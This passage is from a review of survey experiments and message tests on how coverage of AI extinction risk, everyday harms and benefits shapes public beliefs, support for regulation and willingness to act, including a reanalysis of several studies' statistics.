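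The two studies' estimates are also 0.53 points apart, a gap that would arise less than one time in fifty if the true effect were the same in both. That calculation uses a standard error of at most about 0.15 for Study 2, whose *P* value rounds to 0.00 and so is below 0.005. With so many outcomes to compare, the gap may still be chance, but it may also reflect differences between the studies. Half of the people in Study 2 were British, and everyone in it rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind, while the Americans in Study 3 rated all of them.

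Contrast is another possible explanation. People who have just read about human extinction may see losing a job as less serious by comparison, even if they are as worried about their own jobs as before. That would lower ratings of impact but not of likelihood, as in Study 2. In Study 3, the control group also rated every statement about extinction, which might have prompted the same comparison and hidden the difference. Hoes and Gilardi did not test this explanation.

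The article plots the ratings of people who read the benefit headlines, but its main text gives no estimate of whether those headlines made extinction seem less likely, as the affect heuristic implies they should have. That estimate would probably be the most useful number the experiments could supply about two-sided coverage.

In Study 3, participants rated extinction-level harm well below everyday harm on capability and likelihood, and about the same on impact. The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* quotes Gilardi saying people are "much more worried" about present risks, but none of these three ratings measures worry. Anyone who has read about a wrongful arrest caused by AI knows that one can happen, so it is unsurprising that people consider everyday harms more likely than extinction.

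### How far the result reaches

Hoes and Gilardi had a good chance of detecting a large distraction effect, because people initially rated everyday harms fairly high and those ratings had room to fall. The ratings did not fall consistently, which is strong evidence that a few headlines about extinction don't make people stop caring about bias.

Critics such as Hanna and Bender, though, were concerned that stories about extinction displace coverage of everyday harms. If a newspaper has room for one story about AI, a story on extinction takes the place of one on wrongful arrests. A fair test would therefore compare people who read about extinction with people who read about everyday harms. The estimates in the table instead compare reading extinction headlines with reading nothing, so they don't account for what readers would have learned from the displaced story.

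Ratings also don't force anyone to choose. If headlines raise a man's rating of extinction from 5 to 9 out of 10 while his rating of biased software stays at 8, the experiment shows no distraction, but he might now write to his senator about extinction instead of bias. Hoes and Gilardi did ask people to rank the dangers in Studies 1 and 2, but their article tests the distraction hypothesis using the ratings. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports that message tests comparing dangers directly have so far put extinction last, with jobs and children first.

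Participants also answered right after reading five short items. If Van Boven is right that attention keeps a danger frightening, distraction would happen slowly, as people missed stories about bias that would otherwise have appeared, and a single survey can't detect that.

No group read about benefits and risks together. A typical two-sided story weighs cures for disease against human extinction and leaves out everyday harms, such as a translator losing her clients. Such a story might distract readers from those harms more than a warning alone would, because it seems to cover both the good and the bad. Or the good news might make readers view AI more favorably in general and worry less about all its dangers. No one has tested either possibility.

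The results date from the first half of 2024, more than two years before the September 2026 warnings. They would also not reflect any distraction that the May 2023 statement had already caused, because that distraction would have affected the control group too.

### News space, searches, money and laws

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, concludes that Hoes and Gilardi's result counts against the idea that talk of extinction distracts individuals from everyday harms, but does not show whether such talk diverts funding, expertise or regulation. The evidence on those is patchier, and none of it comes from experiments.

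News space is the easiest to check. Among the articles Allaham and colleagues classified, 7.2 percent of those reporting any harm from AI mentioned an existential one. If editors had replaced all of these with articles on other harms, coverage of those harms would have grown by at most 8 percent. The 7.2 percent is an average over almost three years, and the share may have been far higher in the weeks after the statement. Front-page stories and brief items also count equally in it. Still, extinction took up too little of the news in those years to have displaced much coverage of other harms.

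Swoboda and colleagues report a similar pattern in Google searches, where interest in AI ethics and related harms grew or held steady while concern about extinction rose. But ChatGPT made people curious about AI in general, so talk of extinction could have held back searches for "algorithmic bias" even if they rose. Writers who specialise in AI risk also seem to have broadened their interests. *From paperclips to bombs* reports that discussion on LessWrong, an online forum long concerned with extinction, moved towards tangible risks after ChatGPT's release, and that most authors there wrote about the whole range of risks. Tangible risks may include weapons as well as everyday harms.

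Some grants to groups that work on everyday harms grew. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, three months after the statement, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, about four times as much per year. That November, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms. Foundations plan grants months ahead, so the events of that spring may not have influenced the August grant. These figures make a sudden collapse in funding unlikely, but they would not reveal a slower shift of money or graduates away from this work.

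Politicians also continued to address everyday harms. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued five months after the statement, dealt with bias, fraud, disinformation and job displacement. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. Swoboda and colleagues take this as evidence that politicians can address present harms while considering proposals about future ones. But legislators might have passed more on bias or jobs if they had not spent time on the bill that Newsom vetoed.

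The complaint fits the Bletchley Park summit better. Of its four roundtables on risk, three covered subjects connected with extinction and one covered threats to democracy, civil rights and fairness. The British organisers said that other national and international bodies were better placed to handle bias and misinformation. Swoboda and colleagues defend this choice by comparing it to climate summits, which focus on global warming and leave habitat loss to others. The defence is reasonable, but it depends on those other bodies doing the work. Without the fear of extinction, there might also have been no summit at which to discuss fairness.

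At least one prominent critic has changed his mind. When Hoes and Gilardi's article appeared in April 2025, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan said he had been wrong about distraction and had dropped the argument more than a year earlier. He thought it was wrong about advocacy groups as well as individuals, because campaigners on present harms and campaigners on extinction had often benefited from each other's work despite their reluctance to cooperate. Bender still makes the argument. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) reports her telling the BBC that companies use grand warnings to draw attention away from environmental damage and the exploitation of workers. Because her claim is about what companies intend, surveys of people who have read five headlines cannot test it, though lobbying records and internal documents could.

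## Longer articles and emotional appeals: effects on support for AI and for regulation, 2023 to 2026

Experiments with a single sentence or five headlines changed opinions only modestly, perhaps because such short messages give readers little to think about. Other researchers have tried longer texts, from a paragraph to excerpts from three articles, and several also asked people what governments should do about AI. Most of these texts were one-sided. The main exception is a speech about AI and jobs that gave both hopes and fears, so researchers can use it to check whether the effects of good and bad news simply add up.

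### Four hundred words for or against AI

In May 2024, researchers at Georgia State University surveyed 3,165 Americans, chosen to match the national population in age, gender, education, region and race. One group read a 426-word mock news article, "The Benefits of AI: Better Lives for Us All", about more accurate diagnoses, more efficient work, safer streets through facial recognition, and lessons tailored to each pupil. A second group read a 405-word article on the same topics with a negative slant. In that version, for example, pupils might never learn to write and would spend more time with devices than with teachers. A control group read only a one-sentence definition of AI, which the other two groups also saw.

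Everyone then answered questions on seven-point scales. The table shows how far each article moved the average answer from the control group's.

| What people rated | Benefits article | Risks article |
|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on jobs, health care, safety, education and quality of life | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| Whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Support for developing AI further | +0.24 | −0.67 |
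| Importance of federal regulation of AI | no significant change | +0.21 |
| "Scientists should understand all of the problems" before releasing more AI | no significant change | +0.31 |
| Trust in science to solve problems | no significant change | −0.22 |

The risks article changed beliefs about AI's effects twice as much as the benefits article did, and only the risks article detectably changed how much regulation people wanted. It also slightly reduced readers' confidence in science as a whole and increased their agreement with the precautionary principle, the idea that society should hold back a technology that might do serious harm until people understand its dangers.

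The researchers had expected the benefits article to lower support for regulation, but it had no significant effect. Perhaps people who look forward to better diagnoses still want someone to check the software. None of the questions were about extinction, and the risks article mostly described everyday dangers, such as errors and surveillance.

### Who was left in each group

The survey ended early for anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article. The control group had no article, so people who would have rushed through one stayed in. That left 829 people who had read the benefits article, 877 who had read the risks article and 1,330 in the control group. If the groups started out equal in size, the two article groups lost roughly a third of their people.

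People who read carefully may differ from people who skim, for example in age or trust in technology. If the careful readers were already 0.2 points more pessimistic about AI than the control group, which includes both careful readers and skimmers, both estimates in the first row of the table would be 0.2 points too low. The true effects would be +0.60 and −0.60, and bad news would be no more powerful than good news. This would require careful readers to be about 0.56 points more pessimistic than skimmers, a large but not absurd gap. If they were more optimistic than skimmers, the risks article's advantage would be even bigger than the table shows.

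The same doubt applies to regulation. If careful readers cared slightly more about regulation from the start, the true effect of the risks article was smaller than +0.21, and the benefits article may have lowered support in a way the researchers couldn't detect. Comparing the two article groups is more reliable, because both lost their fast readers. Their beliefs about AI's effects differed by 1.20 points, so the articles almost certainly changed what people thought. A better design would give the control group an unrelated article of the same length, with the same time limit.

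The published results also list the same coefficients, 0.24 and −0.67, with identical *P* values, for two different questions. A copying error seems more likely than two closely related questions producing the same figures, so one of those two rows in the table may be wrong. The supplementary regression tables are worth checking before relying on either row. If the figures for support are right, the gap between the two article groups was about 15 percent of the scale, compared with under 5 percent for the one-sentence messages that Bingaman and colleagues tested.

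### What a two-sided article might do

The simplest guess is that a two-sided article combines the effects of the benefits and risks articles. Beliefs about AI's effects would then shift by 0.40 − 0.80 = −0.40, leaving readers more pessimistic than if they had read neither article, but by half as much as if they had read only the risks article. Support for regulation would rise by close to the 0.21 found for the risks article.

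This sum is unreliable, partly because it assumes that people read all 831 words. An article of normal length could include only half of each text, and if half the text has half the effect, the sum is −0.20. The two articles also covered the same topics, so readers of a combined version would see a prediction of better schools in one paragraph and worse schools in the next. Some would discount both claims, while others would remember only the one that matched their existing views. Alternatively, admitting the risks might make the benefits more believable, as Obozintsev suggested after the experiment on emotion-reading gadgets.

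The missing fast readers add to this problem, because summing the two effects counts any error from their absence twice. In the example above, where careful readers were 0.2 points more pessimistic, the true sum would be zero, not −0.40.

### Both sides in one speech

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, tested optimistic and pessimistic messages about AI both separately and together. In October and early November 2024, they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Three groups each read a different speech about automation and AI by an invented politician, and a control group read nothing. The optimistic speech forecast higher productivity and new jobs, and promised policies to promote the technology. The pessimistic speech forecast profits for "tech tycoons", fewer jobs and lower wages, and promised to protect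 workers. The balanced speech called the future uncertain, gave both forecasts and promised both kinds of policy.

People then said whether politicians should intervene on automation and AI, and typed two arguments for their view. A language model sorted these arguments by theme. Finally, people could sign one of three petitions, which were optimistic, pessimistic or balanced like the speeches. The table gives the effect of each speech in percentage points, and two predictions of the balanced speech's effect. The first prediction adds the effects of the one-sided speeches, and the second averages them, as might happen if each side gets half the reader's attention.

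| Response | Optimistic | Pessimistic | Prediction: sum | Prediction: average | Balanced speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politicians should intervene | −2.6 | +6.7 | +4.1 | +2.1 | +4.0 |
| Argues from job losses | −2.9 | +12.1 | +9.2 | +4.6 | +5.5 |
| Makes a pro-market argument | +8.3 | about +1.3 | about +9.6 | about +4.8 | +2.9 |
| Willing to sign any petition | −3.0 | +0.8 | −2.2 | −1.1 | −3.5 |

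(The figure of 1.3 is an average of the results for the three countries.)

On the first question, the sum almost exactly matches the observed result, but this is partly luck, because the group sizes imply a margin of error of about 3.5 points either way for the gap between the two. The average, +2.1, is also compatible with the data, but only just. For the arguments that people typed, the sum is too high. The balanced speech produced 3.7 points fewer arguments from job losses than the sum predicts, slightly more than chance would easily explain, and the shortfall for pro-market arguments is much larger. One reason may be that people had only two boxes to fill, so each argument they typed left less room for others.

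The balanced speech made people more likely to want politicians to act, though its effect was smaller than the pessimistic speech's. In the 2020 experiment, by contrast, reading both sides left support for AI close to the control group's, although the two experiments asked different questions. Hearing both sides might leave people's overall opinion of a technology unchanged but still make them more likely to want someone to manage it. A person who hears that AI may create or destroy jobs could reasonably want the government to prepare for either.

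The effect also varied by country. The balanced speech raised demand for intervention by 8.5 points in Italy, 2.8 in the United States and 0.3 in Germany, and only the Italian figure is statistically significant on its own. Battiston and colleagues report no significant differences between countries, but the gap between Italy and Germany is about 2.8 standard errors, calculated from their tables. The average of +4.0 points is therefore not a reliable prediction for a fourth country.

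### More demand for action, fewer signatures

People who read the balanced speech were more likely to want politicians to intervene, yet they were 3.5 percentage points less likely to be willing to sign any petition than the control group, where 45 percent were willing (last row of the table). Most of the drop was in willingness to sign the optimistic petition. The pessimistic speech, which raised demand for intervention the most, had no significant effect on willingness to sign.

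Uncertainty may discourage people from taking a public stand. But in the speech, the politician also promised to handle the matter with "thoughtful interventions", which gave readers who believed the promise less reason to sign a petition. News articles seldom contain such a promise, so the result may not apply to them. Few people acted on their stated intentions. Only 320 signed on the petition website, and 52 percent of them chose the balanced petition, 36 percent the pessimistic one and 12 percent the optimistic one.

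The speeches mainly changed the minds of people who had disagreed with them. The optimistic speech lowered demand for intervention only among people who had been pessimistic about AI and jobs, and the increase in arguments about job losses after the other two speeches came mostly from optimists. This counts against the idea that people who read both sides stick to their own. Battiston and colleagues also conclude that such messages reduce polarisation. Their index multiplies the share of people who choose the optimistic petition by the share who choose the pessimistic one, so it falls whenever people pick the balanced petition instead. The balanced petition closely echoed a speech that some of them had just read.

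Puzzlingly, all three speeches, including the optimistic one, slightly raised support for limits on big technology companies, for redistribution and for training. Dropout may again explain this. People who read a speech had to answer comprehension questions correctly before they could continue, and some gave up, while the control group had no such questions. The people who remained in the speech groups may therefore have been more attentive, and attentive people may tick more boxes on a list of policies. When the researchers kept only people who had made few mistakes, support for nearly every policy rose further in all three speech groups, which fits this explanation. The main results held when they reweighted the sample by age, gender, education, income and employment, but reweighting by these traits cannot correct for differences in attentiveness.

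About two months later, the researchers surveyed 2,991 of the same people again and found no remaining differences in policy preferences between the groups. Donald Trump had been elected and Germany's government had collapsed in the meantime, and a small effect could have gone undetected in the smaller sample. Still, one speech seems to have had no lasting influence. Changing real-world opinion would probably require people to hear the message repeatedly.

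### Opinions move further than support for regulation

A text can change people's opinions of AI without much changing what they want done about it. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, gave 2,142 Americans either no text or one paragraph on AI and the environment. The positive paragraph said that AI could cut the energy use of American buildings by about 8 percent by 2050, or by 40 percent if combined with other measures. The negative one said that adding AI to every Google search would use as much electricity each year as Ireland. Each paragraph came in two versions, one citing a scientist and the other a news article, but the choice of source made almost no difference.

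On a scale from −100 to +100, the positive text raised people's rating of AI's environmental effect by 20.5 points and the negative text lowered it by 29.4. Support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies changed much less, rising by 5.4 points after the negative text and falling by 4.2 after the positive one.

According to the paper's abstract, positive messages lowered support for regulation, which would contradict the Georgia State result. But the fall of 4.2 points was not statistically significant (one-sided *P* = 0.069). Only the version that cited a news article produced a significant fall, of 6.0 points. A one-sided test counts only effects in the predicted direction and halves the usual *P* value, so even the rise in support after the negative text, with a one-sided *P* of 0.027, would narrowly miss the usual threshold in a two-sided test.

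Dividing each effect by the length of its scale makes the two experiments easier to compare.

| Effect as a share of the scale | Georgia State articles | Environment texts |
|---|---|---|
| Bad news on beliefs about AI | −13% | −15% |
| Good news on beliefs about AI | +7% | +10% |
| Bad news on support for regulation | +3.5% | +2.7% |
| Good news on support for regulation | not significant | −2.1% (not significant) |

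In both experiments, bad news changed beliefs roughly four or five times as much as it changed support for regulation. One reason may be that many people already favoured regulation. In the environment experiment, the control group averaged about 42 on the scale from −100 to +100. Another reason may be that people can think badly of AI without trusting a government to improve it. The 2013 hazard survey found a similarly weak link between perceived risk and the wish for more safety.

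People's support for a policy changed more when the policy matched the subject of the text they read. Reading about efficient buildings raised support for subsidies for AI-controlled heating and cooling by 15.4 points, nearly four times as much as it changed views of regulation in either direction. An article about AI and cancer might therefore increase support for hospital funding more than it reduces support for safety laws.

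The negative text, which was about electricity use, also made readers 10.5 points more pessimistic about AI's effect on humanity in general, a subject it did not mention. The positive text had no significant effect on that rating. The affect heuristic would produce this pattern. Another possible explanation, according to Brodeur and colleagues, is that readers had more reason to generalise from the negative text because it was about AI in general and mentioned ChatGPT, while the positive text was about buildings. Being more pessimistic about AI's effect on humanity is still far from believing that AI will kill everyone.

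### Fear, hope and whether regulation would work

Johanna Roniger, then a master's student at Oxford, tested longer texts about extinction in a survey experiment with 1,200 Americans, described in *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). Three groups each read a version of an article explaining that future AI might cause a catastrophe, either because bad actors misused it or because it escaped control. The fear version covered only the dangers, the hope version stressed promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed version moved from fear to hope. A fourth group read no article. The hopeful passages were about avoiding disaster, so even the mixed version didn't cover AI's potential benefits, such as curing diseases.

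The fear article raised perceived risk the most, followed by the mixed article and then the hope article. After reading the fear article, 9 percent of people gave extinction-level harm the highest rating on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 2 percent in the control group. The share who gave it the lowest rating was a third of the control group's.

All three articles raised support for a federal agency that would regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Support was highest after the hope article, but the differences between the three were not significant, so the experiment does not show that hope works better than fear. The results suggest that an article need not maximize fear to raise support for regulation.

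Roniger's explanation is that people must also believe regulation would work. That belief could outweigh fear. In an invented example, one reader puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent and thinks an agency would remove a fifth of it, a reduction of 2 percentage points. Another puts the chance at 6 percent but thinks an agency would remove half, a reduction of 3 points, so this reader has more reason to support the agency despite being less worried.

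In the survey, people who thought regulation would be effective supported it more, and the hope article seemed to work partly through this belief and partly because readers found it more credible. But Roniger measured these beliefs rather than assigning them at random, so people may have said that regulation works because they already liked it. More fearful people also supported regulation more, so fear and confidence in regulation may both increase support. The fear article had the strongest effect on support for a six-month pause in AI development, and people who felt hopeful were less supportive of a pause. Supporting a pause may require less faith in officials, or a pause may simply appeal to frightened people.

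Roniger wrote all three articles to keep them comparable, but acknowledges that they differed in more than emotion. Some of the analysis was exploratory, and Roniger advises caution because the study tested many things without firm hypotheses.

In the first half of 2026, Hou, Hao and colleagues gave 97 Americans excerpts from three published articles on catastrophic risks and major social harms from AI (*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, 2026). One passage compared the power of AI to that of nuclear weapons. Participants answered questions before and after reading. Afterward, they saw AI's effect on society much less positively and were less confident that testing can make AI safe. But there was no clear change in whether they thought humans might lose control of AI, the belief closest to what the articles warned about. There was also moderate evidence that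 their views on AI replacing human workers changed little or not at all.

A general bad impression of AI could explain why readers' overall verdict changed much more clearly than their specific belief about losing control. But 97 people are too few to rule out a modest change in that belief. The result on safety testing is weaker than it looks, because Hou and colleagues asked different questions before and after, in a fixed order, and the second set may simply have drawn more doubtful answers. They asked the same question about society both times. In their main experiment, with 718 other readers, describing AI in human terms ("how they think") had little or no effect on most answers. An article's content seems to matter more than this aspect of its wording.

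German evidence on fear is also mixed. *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication* (Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger, 2026) reports two experiments run in August 2025. In the first, 862 people read a news-style article about a chatbot that had answered patients' questions better than doctors did. One version stressed progress and the other risk. Readers of the progress version trusted AI more than readers of the risk version, by 0.43 points on a seven-point scale, and neither fear nor hope accounted for the difference.

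That figure, however, applies only to readers whose article described the chatbot in plain terms. The difference was about 0.03 for those who read about its empathy and about −0.05 for those who read about its precision. The average across all three descriptions is only about 0.14. Precise, machine-like wording seems to have reassured people who read about risks, so reading about benefits instead made little difference. How a reporter describes a system may therefore matter as much as whether the article covers benefits or risks.

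In the second experiment, 868 people read an article about AI and labour shortages and then used a chatbot to learn about an unrelated subject. The article had no significant direct effect on their trust in the chatbot. The progress version made people less afraid, and lower fear went with slightly higher trust, but this indirect effect was only about 0.05 points. Every text was one-sided and no group read a neutral version, so Silva Luna and colleagues cannot tell whether progress raised trust or risk lowered it. They also relaxed their rule for excluding careless respondents after recruiting for the first experiment but before analysing any data, because the original rule would have removed almost three-quarters of the sample. The timing makes it less likely that they chose the new rule to get a particular result.

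### An hour of argument at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compared 89 audience members' answers before and after they heard the case that AI is dangerous and objections to it. At the event, held at Harvard on 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. The moderator, Greg Kestin, then spent 35 minutes drawing out the case and raising objections, including that chatbots learn from human writing and so may be better placed to understand human values.

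The audience's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies proceeded largely unimpeded, rose from 50 to 70 percent. People chose from seven ranges, so this was a move of one range. Sixty-one percent did not change their answer, and the mean rose only about 6 points, from 50.5 to 56.9. Nine of the 15 people who had heard little about the subject before raised their estimate, and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it.

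The objections clearly did not cancel out the warning for newcomers. They may have strengthened it, if people found the speaker more convincing for having faced hard questions, or they may have made no difference. There was no comparison audience that heard only the talk, so we can't tell which. Attendees had chosen an event about human extinction, and half already put the risk at about 50% or higher. They heard the case from one of its best-known advocates, who also co-wrote the study, and some may have felt pressure to agree. The event also did not cover AI's promised benefits, which make up half of a typical two-sided article.

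## Which dangers move people to act: message tests, 2025 to 2026

The Harvard audience left with higher estimates of the danger from AI, but someone can think extinction is likely and still never write to a politician about it. Campaigners for new laws need people who will, so several groups have tested which descriptions of AI's dangers are most persuasive. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (November 2025) compared 18 short messages. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) collects two years of interviews and experiments on how to explain AI. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups held in summer 2026.

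| Study | Who ran it | Who took part | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| *From Catastrophic to Concrete* | Seismic Foundation (a campaigning non-profit), Blue State (an agency) and the Centre for Future Generations (a think tank) | 1,063 Americans | Persuasion: which messages people said would make them act |
| Kestin and Soares | The event's moderator and its speaker | 89 members of the audience | Belief, and agreement that extinction is a priority |
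| FrameWorks Institute | A non-profit think tank that advises campaigners | 8,255 Americans | Mainly belief, about bias and what AI is |
| Engagious | An opinion research firm | Conservative and liberal men and women, number not given | Persuasion: reactions to scripts, and policy support |

None of the four publications lists an outside funder or client. Most of the people behind them wanted the public to take AI's dangers more seriously, though they disagreed about which dangers. None of the studies measured actions such as sending letters, signing petitions or giving money.

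### AI near the bottom of the list

In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. But 60 percent were concerned about AI replacing human relationships and 57 percent about it causing mass unemployment, according to the foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025).

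These answers are compatible. A low rank for AI understates how much people care about its effects, because someone who fears that AI will take their job may list "unemployment" as a problem but not "AI". In a Swedish follow-up, people named war and terrorism, and crime and violence, as their country's biggest problems, and Futurion (2026) reports that they expected AI to make both worse.

AI ranks higher in a newer poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, described by GZERO Media (2026). Just over a third put AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security. Concern may have grown in the year between the polls, but the newer poll also covered different countries, including Nigeria and Vietnam, and asking about the next five years makes people more likely to name a technology they expect to spread.

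Seismic also sorted its respondents into 20 groups by attitude and picked out five that combined concern about AI with a habit of civic action. One group, the "World Guardians", consists of fairly affluent, slightly older people who vote, sign petitions and worry about climate change. They see little threat from AI to their own jobs, but 57 percent worry about it making decisions in war. The people most likely to act on AI may therefore not be those whose jobs are most at risk.

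### How a best-worst test works

When researchers ask people to rate messages from 1 to 5, many give almost everything a 4 or a 5. A best-worst test, which market researchers call maximum difference scaling or MaxDiff, instead shows people a few messages at a time and makes them pick the most and the least compelling.

Suppose a woman sees four invented messages, about jobs, children, weapons and extinction. She picks jobs as the most compelling and extinction as the least. Those two clicks settle five of the six possible comparisons:

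- jobs beats children
- jobs beats weapons
- jobs beats extinction
- children beats extinction
- weapons beats extinction

Only the order of children and weapons remains unknown, and a later screen may settle it. A simple score for each message is the number of "most" choices minus the number of "least" choices, divided by the number of times the message appeared. With 100 respondents who each see one screen, the result might look like this:

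| Invented message | "Most" | "Least" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 45 | 10 | +0.35 |
| Children | 30 | 15 | +0.15 |
| Weapons | 15 | 30 | −0.15 |
| Extinction | 10 | 45 | −0.35 |

The scores add up to zero because every "most" comes with a "least", and they would do so whether all four messages were excellent or all four were useless. A negative score means only that a message did poorly relative to the others, not that it put anyone off.

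### Jobs first, extinction last

In the main test, on 20 and 21 October 2025, respondents each saw 15 screens of four messages and were asked which would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. The 18 messages covered jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk, with three messages on each theme. All six themes concern harms, so the test only compared one-sided messages with each other.

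Jobs scored highest, children second, and weapons in the middle. People more often picked inequality, mental health and existential risk as least compelling, and existential risk scored lowest.

Respondents completed almost 16,000 screens, enough to make this ranking fairly stable for the 18 sentences tested. The ranking of the themes is less certain, because each theme had only three sentences and one clumsy sentence could lower its average a lot. One mental health message, in the voice of someone whose AI therapist had made them doubt what was real, did so badly that it pulled down the theme's average, which would otherwise have been about zero. Three better sentences about extinction might have moved that theme up the ranking. The result for children depends less on any one sentence, since all three messages did about equally well.

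Existential risk was the weakest or second weakest theme for most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24, although the abstract describes it as the weakest "across all demographics". People aged 25 to 34 responded most to inequality, and weapons did best among Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

A high score in a message test does not guarantee action either. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about their jobs but seldom connected that worry with politics. They often thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their own position. A message about jobs could therefore score highest and still lead people to retrain rather than sign a petition.

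### Three explanations that the test did not examine

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* offers three psychological reasons why warnings of extinction fail to mobilise people:

- **Avoidance of death.** According to terror management theory, reminders of death make people anxious, and they defend themselves by playing down or rejecting the message.
- **Poor grasp of exponential growth.** Something that doubles every year is about 1,000 times as large after ten years, but most people guess far too low. They may therefore think that dangerous AI is much further off than it is.
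- **Lack of personal reference.** People remember and respond to information better when they can connect it with their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

The test did not examine any of these theories. It recorded which messages people chose, but not their anxiety about death, how fast they thought AI was improving, or whether a message reminded them of their own lives. The paper describes applying these theories to AI as "inferential" and calls for controlled experiments.

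Avoidance of death probably doesn't fully explain the paper's results, since messages about weapons of mass destruction presumably remind people of death too, yet they scored better than messages about extinction. Personal reference seems to fit the success of jobs and children, but children was also the second-favourite theme among people who weren't parents, and the over-65s, many of whom have retired, responded especially strongly to both themes. The paper suggests that the over-65s may have been thinking of their grandchildren. If that counts as personal, a warning about extinction should too, since it threatens the same grandchildren.

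The paper also uses Google searches as a rough sign of interest. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the 2023 statement on extinction and the Bletchley Park summit, then rose in late August 2025, when the news covered the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had confided in a chatbot. One jump in searches can't show which feature of the story mattered, such as that it involved a child or that the harm had already happened.

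A simpler possible explanation is that respondents did not believe AI could end humanity. Another is that they believed it but doubted that a petition would help, which would fit Roniger's finding that people who expected regulation to work supported it more.

### How a credible message can lose

A best-worst test measures how appealing messages are relative to each other, so people can find even the least appealing message on a screen true and moving. Suppose two respondents, Ana and Ben, could rate exactly, from 0 to 10, how willing each message made them to write to their representative.

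| Message | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 9 | 3 |
| Children | 8 | 2 |
| Weapons | 7 | 1 |
| Extinction | 6 | 0 |

Ana and Ben would make the same two choices on the screen. But if people write a letter whenever their willingness reaches 5, Ana would write one after seeing the extinction message, while Ben wouldn't write one after any message. The test would rank extinction last and wouldn't show this difference.

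Believing a warning is also only part of what makes a person act. Ana may fully accept the scientists' warning but think her letter can't stop companies on the other side of the world from building dangerous systems. A letter about chatbots for children might lead to an age limit within a year. She would reasonably choose the message about children, even if she thinks extinction is the worse danger.

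Extinction's last place in the best-worst test is compatible with the experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, in which headlines about extinction made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. A best-worst test has no control group, so it can't show whether a message about extinction moves people to act. Showing that would take a survey experiment that counts the letters people send.

### Agreement without a choice

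One question in the Harvard survey shows how much difference a forced choice makes. Kestin and Soares asked whether people agreed with the 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Agreement rose from 93 percent before the event to 96 percent afterwards. The share who agreed strongly rose from 73 to 85 percent, an increase of about 11 people.

People did not have to give anything up to agree with the statement. Support was also high among people who had not chosen to attend a talk on the subject, with 70 percent of 1,001 American voters agreeing with the same sentence in a July 2023 poll. A large majority of Americans could therefore endorse the warning in one survey, and a similar public could rank it last in another, without anyone changing their mind.

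The event also made people more sure of their estimates. Average confidence rose from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, and by 0.80 points among those who had previously heard only a little about the subject. Confident people may be more willing to act, but the survey didn't measure whether they were.

Dropout may have inflated these results. About 180 people attended and 129 answered the first survey, but only 89 of those could be matched to a response on the second. If unconvinced listeners were more likely to leave early, the results would overstate how persuasive the event was.

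### Telling people that AI is not aware

The work by FrameWorks Institute had a different aim. Its researchers wanted people to understand that AI can absorb society's prejudices from data, and they regarded fear of a machine takeover as a misconception that gets in the way. Between July 2022 and August 2024 they held 100 short interviews, a pilot survey of 250 people, six focus groups of six people each, and three survey experiments with 7,867 adults. (These add up to 8,253, two fewer than the published total.)

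The survey experiments compared short messages with no message, and none of the messages was about extinction. One message described AI as an "echo" of society's biases. When it included the claim that AI also echoes the interests of powerful people, agreement that biased generative AI causes harm was 6.5 percent higher than in the control group. Without that claim, agreement was 1.75 percent higher, which was not a significant difference.

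Some of the reported effects are probably due to chance. The institute tested 32 messages on five sets of questions, which makes about 160 comparisons. About eight of these should pass the usual threshold for statistical significance even if no message worked, and the institute doesn't describe any correction for this. Its surveys also asked about support for new laws and whether a candidate's position on AI would affect people's votes, but the published figures cover only beliefs about bias and about AI's need for humans, so they don't show whether the messages increased policy support.

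Evidence on fear of an AI takeover comes mostly from the interviews and focus groups. Some participants had argued that AI thinks for itself and might one day take over. According to the FrameWorks Institute, these participants seemed reassured when they read that AI finds patterns in data but isn't aware or conscious as humans are.

This reassurance rests on a weak argument, because a system does not need to be conscious to do great damage or escape its operators' control, just as a virus can spread without being aware of anything. The definition made catastrophe less credible to these participants without addressing the reasons scientists give for fearing it.

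Concrete examples also changed what the groups discussed. One described police software that relies on old arrest records and so sends more patrols to Black neighbourhoods that officers have already over-policed. After reading such examples, the groups talked less about AI as a threat to humanity's existence and more about preventing harm. This resembles the distraction hypothesis in reverse, since everyday harms drew attention away from extinction. But the sessions had no control group, and the facilitators chose the examples. A two-hour discussion also shows only what people paid attention to during the session, which may differ from what they worry about at home.

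### An incident in place of a warning

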